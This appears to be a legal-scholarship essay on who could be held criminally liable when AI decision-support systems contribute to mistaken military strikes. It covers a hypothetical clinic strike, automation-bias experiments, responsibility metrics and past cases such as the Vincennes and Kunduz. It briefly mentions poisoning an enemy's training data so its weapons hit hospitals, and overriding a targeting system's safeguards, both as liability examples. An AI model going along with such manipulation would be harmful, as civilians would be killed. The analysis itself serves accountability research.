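In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), published less than four weeks after the attack, Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure to verify a target can help to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. On this view, calling the strike a mistake does not end the criminal inquiry. Recent satellite images of the school showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields, and the missile struck during school hours. Bo concludes that the staff who prepared the target would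 struggle to argue that they neither intended such an attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one.

The argument is more convincing for recklessness than for intent. Almost anyone who looked at a recent image could have foreseen that the missile would hit a school, but an officer who never looked may have foreseen nothing. That officer was very careless, but carelessness is not enough under either treaty. The July allegation, made after Bo wrote, that officials had bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence would strengthen the case if true. Someone who bypasses such an alert has been warned of a risk, but is still far from virtually certain that the building is a school.

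A prosecutor would also have to prove that the same person committed the necessary act and had the necessary state of mind. The analyst who reportedly identified the school in 2019 did not approve the strike. A criminal court can't convict one officer based on what another knew, although lawyers judging the state can arguably combine what its officials knew.

Bo thought in March that human error was the key factor at Minab. If the military turned out to have used AI with outdated data, Bo would treat that as a further failure of precaution, because planners can choose which datasets AI platforms use and can set them to flag old data. The person who chose the settings would then become relevant to the inquiry, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what that person knew.

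### The clinic chain, person by person

Lawyers call the ways of taking part in a crime modes of liability. A perpetrator commits the crime alone, jointly with others or through another person. Someone can also be liable for ordering a crime, aiding it or, as a superior, failing to prevent or punish it. Ordering, aiding and command responsibility all depend on a crime by somebody else. In the original story, everyone believed the building was a signals post, so there was no crime for anyone to order, aid or fail to prevent. Small changes to the story show who could become liable.

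The launch crew carried out the attack but knew only the coordinates, so they lacked the required state of mind (mens rea). In a different case, the crew might have seen patients on a live video feed while the missile was in flight and chosen not to divert it, although they could have. Coco thinks a person can perpetrate a crime by omission if they had a legal duty to act. Bo expects such cases to become more important as people spend more time supervising machines.

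If the commander knew about the clinic and the crew did not, the crew would have committed no crime. A prosecutor would therefore do better to charge the commander with perpetration through another person than with ordering. The Rome Statute allows this "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco notes that the German scholar Kai Ambos regards ordering as a form of perpetration through another person. The commander would be convicted of the same killings on either charge.

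The lawyer could be liable for aiding a war crime if, for example, the commander says openly that the building is a clinic and the lawyer, hoping for promotion, writes that the attack would be lawful. Under customary law as the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it, knowingly giving substantial help is enough. The Rome Statute requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and the lawyer could argue that the purpose was to get promoted. If the commander had honestly believed the file, there would be no crime to aid, even if the lawyer's advice was poor.

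An analyst who knew about the clinic but forwarded it as a signals post could be liable as a perpetrator who committed the crime through the commander and crew, who would be innocent instruments. An analyst who saw the old date and ignored it would be reckless at most, and the ICC probably could not convict on that basis.

International criminal law does not punish the database keeper for missing a review, but it would punish a keeper who recorded a clinic as a signals post in order to have it bombed. Coco gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts an enemy's training data so that the enemy's weapons strike hospitals and shelters. He would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, because the weapon is a tool. A keeper whose false entry deceived a human commander would more naturally be a perpetrator through another person.

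Developers are the hardest to hold criminally liable. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that prosecutors would have to show that the law of war applied at the relevant time, that the developer's or programmer's conduct was linked to an armed conflict, and that it helped to cause the crime. Designing a summary screen in peacetime might not meet the first two requirements. The timing rules are looser for aiding a crime, since tribunals have accepted help given long before the crime and far away from it. A developer who kept maintaining the software after learning that officers were using it to attack clinics deliberately might be guilty of aiding those attacks. A developer who knew only that the screen caused honest officers to make mistakes would not be guilty of aiding, because those mistakes were not crimes.

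Prosecutors could charge several people as joint perpetrators if those people had shared a plan. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a system's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. All three would be joint perpetrators if their plan was virtually certain to lead to a crime and each contribution was essential. The six people in the clinic chain shared no such plan, and each assumed that the others had done their jobs.

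Command responsibility might cover a general above the commander. It requires that the general had effective control over the subordinate who committed the crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or have the subordinate punished. As for state of mind, the ICC requires only that a military commander "should have known" about the crime, which is close to negligence.

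Spadaro's analysis of malfunctioning weapons suggests how liability could change after a first mistake. If a strike is based on an outdated entry, neither the commander nor the general may be guilty, but both are then on notice of the risk. If the general leaves the procedure unchanged and the commander approves another old entry, the commander may be reckless, and under a law that punishes recklessness the general could be liable for not preventing the crime. But if the general had kept the first report secret, the commander's second mistake would also be innocent, and the subordinate would have committed no crime. A prosecutor would then have to charge the general as a perpetrator and prove the general's own intent or recklessness.

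### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

People who discuss military AI often use "command responsibility" loosely. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from a research institute in The Hague, warns that some of these uses diverge from international criminal law. Michael Scharf, an American law professor, and Isabelle Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility itself. Their article is about decision support systems, and its main examples are Lavender and the Gospel.

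Scharf and Bazzy would treat such a system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it. A commander's traditional duties are to train subordinates, to intervene before they break the law, and to discipline them afterwards. In their proposal, training software means designing, testing and updating it to respect the law of war, and intervening means monitoring the system and being able to override it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the software. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each in charge of a different part of the system.

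This approach is attractive because it sets a lower standard for the accused's state of mind. In the clinic case, a prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone knew about the patients, only that the commander or developer should have known the software was relying on entries nobody had reviewed.

Their second proposal concerns accessories. In 2014 the ICC convicted Katanga as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and other help to the attackers, knowing what they intended. Scharf and Bazzy would apply this reasoning to people who knowingly deploy an AI system with known or reasonably foreseeable risks. Those people would be accessories to the war crimes that result, and the system would be their "digital co-perpetrator".

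Software can't have a guilty mind, which is a problem for both ideas. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite Acquaviva's *Crimes without Humanity* (2023), which argues that the Rome Statute's rule on superiors is centred on human beings and may leave a gap when a machine does the harm. Spadaro develops the objection most fully, in the context of autonomous weapons. Command responsibility concerns a relationship between people, and courts look for evidence of it in powers such as promoting, disciplining and removing subordinates. The superior is liable for a crime that a subordinate committed or was about to commit, and every element of that crime must be present, including mens rea. The superior must also be able to punish the subordinate or refer the case to a prosecutor, which nobody can do with a machine.

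Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who defend command responsibility for autonomous weapons, answer part of this by arguing that the subordinate's outward act should be enough. They point out that a superior may still be liable when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as a serious mental disorder. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has mens rea. The reply is persuasive because an excuse protects a person who did something criminal from punishment, but does not turn an event without any guilty mind into a crime.

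Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent. They argue that prosecutors should therefore find the people at fault, and that courts could treat the software as an unindicted co-perpetrator without recognising it as a legal person. They compare the software to a subordinate because, unlike an ordinary weapon, it shapes decisions within the chain of command. They explain whom they want to punish but don't identify the crime. An unindicted co-perpetrator is ordinarily someone who took part in the crime but whom the prosecutor did not charge. If the software can't intend anything and the approver was honestly mistaken, nobody has committed the war crime that the superior was supposed to prevent.

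The Katanga judgment doesn't fill this gap, because the attackers in that case were humans who meant to commit crimes. The court convicted Katanga under a clause that refers to a "group of persons" with a common purpose, and Coco doubts that it extends easily to an AI system acting without coordinated human direction. The clause could apply to a supplier who knowingly equips an army that means to kill civilians, but it would not apply if the army killed them by mistake.

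Scharf and Bazzy also claim that accessory liability would give developers no reason to stay ignorant of how their systems work. But Katanga's guilt depended on what he knew, and the same rule would give developers a reason to stay ignorant. Only a "should have known" standard would remove that reason, and it would be a new rule for accessories. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so they may have less freedom to adapt the law than Scharf and Bazzy assume.

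Legislators could achieve much of what Scharf and Bazzy want more directly by making it a separate offence for a superior to neglect supervision of a targeting system. The general in the clinic case would then be liable for bad supervision instead of a war crime that nobody committed, and would presumably receive a lower sentence. Coco mentions a related reading that treats command responsibility as an offence of failing to act, though he thinks it could require significant legal development.

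*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes keeping the requirement of fault but introducing a presumption that shifts the evidentiary burden to superiors, because opaque software makes fault hard to prove. This would give commanders a reason to keep good records. But the Rome Statute gives defendants a right against any reversal of the burden of proof, so the ICC probably could not adopt the presumption without an amendment to the Statute.

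### Criminal liability without fault

Some lawyers would drop the requirement of fault. Mia Swart argues in *Constructing Electronic Liability for International Crimes* that the requirement can be overcome and that strict liability could be an acceptable basis for responsibility. Coco reports a narrower proposal by Christine Carpenter, who would limit strict liability to AI-enabled attacks so dangerous that reasonable care could not remove the risk.

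Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability partly because a war crimes conviction condemns the offender morally and so should require moral fault. They also argue that strict liability would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute while states are reluctant to accept new limits on how they fight, and that reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken the existing rules.

Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake tried to derive strict liability from existing case law. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that members of a joint criminal enterprise could be guilty of crimes outside their plan if these were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. Scharf and Bazzy answer that a foreseeability test still involves fault. They add that the doctrine has a weak legal basis, that the Rome Statute omits it, and that the court trying Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia refused to apply it. The doctrine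 would not apply to the clinic strike anyway, because it requires a shared criminal plan and this army was trying to hit a signals post.

Their proposal could come close to strict liability in practice. Every commander should know that software sometimes makes mistakes, and if that were enough for guilt, any mistake could lead to a conviction. Spadaro fears that anyone in nominal control of a weapon would always be liable as its superior. To avoid this, a court would have to ask whether the commander should have known about a specific weakness, such as the unreviewed entries, and could have done something about it. Crootof, who proposes compensation through war torts instead, favors a higher threshold and thinks no one should be criminally liable without intent or recklessness.

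### Courts that could hear a case

Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. Finding a court with jurisdiction may be as difficult as proving mens rea. The ICC can try people for crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by a member's nationals. It can also act if a non-member accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers a situation to it. The United States, Israel, Iran, Russia and China are not members.

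In the Minab case, both the territory and the suspects therefore belong to states that are not members of the court. Iran could declare that it accepts the court's jurisdiction, even over past events, but that would also expose Iranian officials to investigation. The United States could veto a Security Council referral.

Palestine joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2015, and the court's judges ruled in 2021 that its jurisdiction extends to Gaza, which Israel disputes. In November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The charges included responsibility, as civilian superiors, for intentionally directing attacks against civilians. According to the court's announcement, the prosecutor's material supported findings on only two such incidents. The announcement did not identify them or mention AI,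 but the small number suggests that intent is hard to prove in individual strikes, even at the warrant stage.

A country's courts can also try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad if its law provides for universal jurisdiction. The immunity that would probably defeat a lawsuit against the United States in Europe does not necessarily protect an individual soldier. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the prosecution of a former Afghan army officer for war crimes, although he had acted in an official role. However, the police usually have to be able to reach the suspect, and the prosecutor needs evidence from another country's classified targeting files.

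The country whose army carried out the strike has the files and the suspects, and its military law may also punish lesser degrees of fault. The US War Crimes Act does not cover grave breaches of the First Additional Protocol, because the United States never ratified it. But the US military normally charges its own members with ordinary offences under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, two of which require only negligence. Negligent homicide carries up to three years in prison. The killing must be unlawful, so a court martial would have to decide whether the mistake about the target was reasonable. Dereliction of duty applies to service members who neglect duties they knew or should have known they had.

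If American forces had carried out the clinic strike, an analyst who failed to open the full record as instructed could face a dereliction charge, as could a uniformed keeper who skipped a required review. Prosecutors would not have to show that either foresaw the deaths. A civilian developer working in the United States would normally be outside military jurisdiction. The general might also avoid a charge, because giving an analyst only five minutes for each target is not dereliction unless a rule or custom of the service required more. The armed forces decide whether to bring such charges, and the people with the clearest written duties are often junior.

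## Whether human approval is a judgement or a formality

An approver has one of the clearest duties in the decision chain, which makes them easy to charge and blame. Most moral and legal arguments for blaming them assume that they could judge the target for themselves and did so. An approver who could have judged the target but didn't was careless, but if they had no way to judge it, the blame moves towards whoever designed the procedure. An approval is a formality if the approver would have given it regardless of the truth about the target. How often that happens is partly a factual question, and several experiments now provide relevant evidence.

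### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). A commander makes the second kind of error by assuming that a database entry is current because nothing on the screen suggests otherwise. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable. The officials who reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike may be an example, though they may just have been in a hurry.

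Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that this was still under way.

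Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. The participants were also barely able to do the task alone. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, and guessing would have given them 2.5. They had good reason to want help, so listening to an adviser doesn't obviously show that they were biased.

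The same task gave a more encouraging result with future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the public group. They also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public group hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets were no better than the public group at accepting correct advice.

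Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores, but the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took a survey about enemy aircraft.

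People deferred far more in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but not that it agreed or disagreed at random.

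| | Experiment 1 (laboratory) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disputed them, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine did so in a text box. The text box is much closer to what an officer sees on a targeting screen.

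When the robot agreed with participants, they almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the robot's agreement gave them no information. An approver whose own impression matches the software's assessment may likewise feel that two sources have confirmed the target.

Participants kept some judgement of their own. They were less likely to reverse a correct answer, or one that identified civilians. It was also not foolish of them to trust the robot, given what they knew. They had only a blurred memory to rely on and no feedback on their own performance or the robot's, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The experiments show that people in this position will follow useless advice, which is a good reason not to put approvers in that position.

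In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labels the people and objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions, for better or worse, in fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. The researchers conclude that some of the ethical worry about such software is premature, and that some of the hope may also be unfounded.

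These results most likely differ because some participants could see more for themselves than others. The Australian participants could see the scene, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. Confidence also mattered in Holbrook's experiments. In the first, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. An officer looking at a clear picture of a tank is in a position like that of the Australian participants, while one given a score of 83 for a man they have never heard of is closer to the position of Holbrook's.

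### Moral decisions and the feeling of responsibility

Besides identifying a target, an approver may also have to decide whether an attack is worth the risk to civilians. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025) compared how military cadets acting as drone operators made that choice without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

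If an aggressive system and a conservative one lead the same officer to different decisions about the same civilians, then whoever sets how cautious the system is has helped make the decision, and the officer's approval is harder to treat as a safeguard. Feeling less responsible doesn't reduce the officer's actual responsibility, but it may make them less careful.

People may not notice this influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants advised by a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality. One called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. None mentioned following it blindly, and those who complied gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Those reasons may have been sincere and sufficient, but people can also adopt a recommendation first and find reasons for it afterwards,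 so an officer's statement that they made up their own mind is weak evidence that they did.

### How far the results carry over to war

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. A military approver has a staff, a file and legal advice, and knows that a mistake will kill real people. This could make them more careful than a volunteer at a computer.

The experiments may understate the problem, because participants in both the aircraft and the drone tasks gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an approver usually sees a nomination first and may never form a separate view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that overtrust might be reduced if people had time to deliberate before seeing the AI's recommendation, or if the system gave its view only on request.

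The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than an army would tolerate. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors but may make people worse at catching those that remain, because an officer who has seen 200 correct target nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next to wrongly name a clinic. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

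The aircraft study also leaves out the kind of error behind the clinic strike. It counted automation bias only when people who disagreed with the machine changed their answer to match it, so it missed participants who had already made the same mistake as the machine. In the clinic case, the software, the analyst and the lawyer all relied on one old record, so the commander never saw any disagreement. Even a commander with no automation bias would probably have approved the strike based on that file. Training people to resist automation bias would do little in such a case unless it also taught them to ask why the assessments agreed.

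### Eighty-six seconds

Many people suspect from the pace of strikes in recent wars that human approval was a formality. On the first day of the war on Iran, US forces reportedly attacked 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. That is too little time for anyone to open a target's full record, compare it with recent imagery and consider the civilians nearby.

But many people work in parallel, and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war. If ten reviewers had spent eight hours a day for 20 working days on those 1,000 targets, they would have spent 1,600 hours in total, or 96 minutes per target, regardless of how quickly the strikes followed. A commander may also have approved a group of targets together, after a long or short briefing.

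A target file prepared in advance can go out of date. Ninety-six minutes of review in January can't establish who is in a building on the morning of 28 February. Targets that come up during the fighting can't be reviewed in advance. If 900 of the 1,000 targets had been ready for months and 100 were new that day, the average would not be accurate for either group.

An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. This is much better evidence of a formality, because it describes the review itself, but it is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the important human judgement was the choice of a threshold, and the officers who approved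 individual names had less to decide than their role suggests.

### Measuring the human share

Two Israeli engineers have tried to put a number on how much the human contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about an action that remains once the machine's output is known:

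human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action (whether to strike) and Y is the machine's output (whether it nominated the candidate). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when the result is certain. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the strike that remains after learning whether the machine nominated the candidate.

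Suppose the software nominates half of all candidates, and the approver passes 95 per cent of the nominations and no other candidates. The chance that any given candidate is struck is 0.475, so H(Z), the uncertainty about whether a candidate is struck, is about 0.998 bits. Once the software's output is known, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.286 bits for nominated candidates and 0 for the others, who are never struck. The average is 0.143 bits. The human share is this average divided by H(Z), or about 0.14. If the approver passes only 70 per cent of nominations, the share rises to about 0.47. If the approver passes every nomination, the share is 0, because anyone who knew the software's output could predict every strike.

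This reflects one feature of a formality, but it doesn't distinguish careful agreement from careless agreement. Suppose the software assesses 2,000 candidate targets and nominates 1,000. Those include 50 civilian sites nominated by mistake, and the 1,000 it leaves out are all civilian.

| What the approver does | Human share | Civilian sites struck |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 1,000 nominations | 0 | 50 |
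| Checks every file and refuses the 50 mistakes | 0.14 | 0 |
| Refuses 50 nominations at random | 0.14 | About 47 |
| Refuses 300 nominations at random | 0.47 | 35 |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin for all 2,000 candidates | 1 | About 525 |

The best approver in the table has the same score as one of the laziest, and the approver with the highest score made no judgement at all. A high approval rate therefore does not prove that approval is a formality, and rewarding approvers for disagreeing with the software could lead to more civilian deaths.

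The result also depends on which candidates one counts. If the software nominates only one candidate in a hundred, the share attributed to the approver who passes 95 per cent of nominations falls from 0.14 to about 0.04, although their conduct hasn't changed. If one counts only the nominated files, which may be all the approver sees, the software's output no longer varies and the share becomes 1. An army could therefore use the same decisions to argue either that its officers contributed almost nothing or that they contributed almost everything.

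Douer and Meyer measure a person's causal responsibility for an outcome, not their blame for it, mainly so that designers can compare systems before building them. In their example, a weapon detects and classifies targets, and a person decides whether it attacks. Even a perfectly rational person's share of causal responsibility falls as the machine improves, because it makes sense to rely more on a better machine. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, that share drops below 20 per cent. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and that it may expose people to legal liability and self-blame for outcomes they barely influenced.

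The paper is right that having a person present guarantees little, but a small share of responsibility under the entropy measure doesn't mean that the approver was powerless. In the paper's example, the human has the final word on every attack, so a refusal would have stopped any given strike. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the same approver would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for each strike. The entropy measure describes how predictable an approver is over many decisions, while Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on what would have changed a particular decision. An inquiry into the clinic strike would be more concerned with the particular decision.

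*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures of a person's responsibility for a single past event. One compares what the person should have believed given all the information they had with what they should have believed given only the machine's information and given only their own. It is 0 if their own information added nothing to the machine's. The clinic commander, who had only the file, would score 0 or close to it.

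The other measures how reasonable the person's action was, which partly answers the objection about careful agreement:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

Someone who agrees with the machine when the evidence supports agreement scores 1, while someone whose choice was worth one unit less than the best alternative scores about 0.37. But somebody has to decide how many units a civilian life is worth, and the score also depends on the size of the unit. If an investigator halved the unit, the same gap would be two units and the score would fall to 0.14.

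This measure also takes the person's information as given. The clinic commander might score 1 without ever having asked how old the record was, because approving an attack on a well-documented signals post looks reasonable. The calculation can show that the commander responded sensibly to the file, but not whether a commander should have accepted a file like that.

### Influence before the moment of approval

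Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo think the debate puts too much weight on the final decision. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), they examine Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza and argue that software described as a mere aid has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. The software can therefore restrict or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions, even though a person still gives the order.

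Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, writes that armed forces are adding AI at several points in the targeting cycle, especially to develop targets, analyse the available means of attack and carry out missions. Dorsey adds that people tend to regard errors in these systems as harmless because a human can correct them later. But by the time a nomination reaches the approver, the software may have influenced which targets are on the list, their order, the choice of weapon and the casualty estimate. Although the approver can reject any of these, they can't easily notice if something has been left out.

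The missing information may matter legally. When several objectives would bring a similar military advantage, Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one that seems likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose an army could cut a supply route by destroying either a bridge in a town or one in open country. If the software ranks the town bridge first because more lorries use it, and the approver sees only that nomination, they may judge it carefully without making the comparison the law requires.

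Dorsey's main concern is proportionality. Armed forces already use numbers to manage it, such as a casualty cutoff value, which limits the expected civilian deaths in a strike. Suppose the limit is ten and the software estimates eight. An officer may take this as permission, but the legal test is whether eight deaths would be excessive for this target. They might be acceptable if the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, and plainly excessive if it is one junior fighter. Dorsey fears that software will turn more of this judgement into calculation, and faster. She accepts that the trend began before AI, so removing the software would not by itself restore the judgement.

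There are also serious arguments for using AI assessments. Dorsey agrees that these tools can give commanders a better picture of the battlefield and sometimes help prevent violations of the law. She cites a 2022 report by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, on using AI to reduce civilian harm. Holbrook and colleagues also think AI recommendations could save lives where the software performs better than people.

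If the software identifies targets more accurately than analysts do, deference may be the right policy. Suppose analysts working alone misidentify ten targets in every hundred and the software misidentifies four. An officer who replaced the software's answers with their own would make more mistakes than one who approved every nomination without looking. The second officer's approval would be a formality, but it would result in fewer civilian deaths.

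That argument depends on the software's error rate holding in the conditions of the war, which someone has to check. It also leaves out a better arrangement, in which the approver has evidence that the software lacks. With a 4 per cent error rate, 1,000 nominations contain 40 mistakes. If an approver with separate, recent imagery catches three-quarters of them, ten remain. An approver who sees only the record that the software used may catch none, however conscientious they are. More time would help the first approver, but the second would still have only the same record.

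The case for deference is also stronger for identification than for proportionality. Whether a building is a clinic is a question of fact, so an army can test software on known examples and count its errors. No such test can show that a program is right about how many deaths would be excessive, because people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts. An officer might reasonably rely on well-tested software to identify a building, but would still have to decide whether destroying it would justify the deaths of the people next door.

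## Whether the gap is new: investigations of earlier strikes

Militaries killed people by mistake long before software recommended targets. If nobody was held responsible for those deaths either, the cause may be weak investigations or laws that excuse honest mistakes, rather than AI. Four American cases help to test this: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, an attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021.

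### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when they mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded its data, so investigators could compare what the computers showed with what the crew remembered. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the differences almost second by second.

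The sailor who identified aircraft left a sensor set to the Iranian airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. He probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there, and he reported an F-14. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing and had reached 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship. Navy doctors suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The investigators also thought he might have read out the range as the altitude.

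The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the true altitude. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The regional task force commander agreed to the attack but had no usable data link to check the ship's account.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the ship's computer system alone. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, but the system's design still played a part. Its large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, recommended looking at ways to display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

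At least five people contributed to the decision, and none of them received a lasting penalty. Fogarty recommended no action against anyone. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, nevertheless sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe advised withdrawing the letter, partly because such letters are meant to be private lessons and the publicity had made privacy impossible. The defence secretary agreed, and a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) records the president's approval. Crowe argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight.

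Fogarty was hardly independent, because he was on the staff of Central Command, which was running the Gulf operation. But he had excellent records that showed which reports were false and when the crew made them. Nobody was held responsible for the deaths because senior officials judged the mistakes excusable, and better data would not have changed that judgement.

### The Patriot batteries

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Tornado case is the closest of the four to AI decision support, because the computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile and the battery's crew then decided to fire.

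A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising missiles that home in on radar were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so roughly three alerts in ten would be wrong. A crew that knew only the error rate per flight would trust the alerts far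 too much.

The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, firing doctrine, crew training and airspace control. Each factor involved people who had written a rule or approved a design, but the published summary did not assess those people individually. There seems to be no public record of anyone being prosecuted for either loss.

### Kunduz and Kabul

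In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban were thought to hold. According to the investigation that Central Command released in 2016, the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. A failed communications link kept them from receiving updates in flight. When the coordinates led them to an open field, they chose the hospital because it roughly matched a verbal description of the target. Headquarters received the hospital's coordinates about a minute before the shooting began and had them on its own no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match in time.

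Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling to removal from command. It found that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but it did not treat the attack as a war crime because they had not meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, which needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it.

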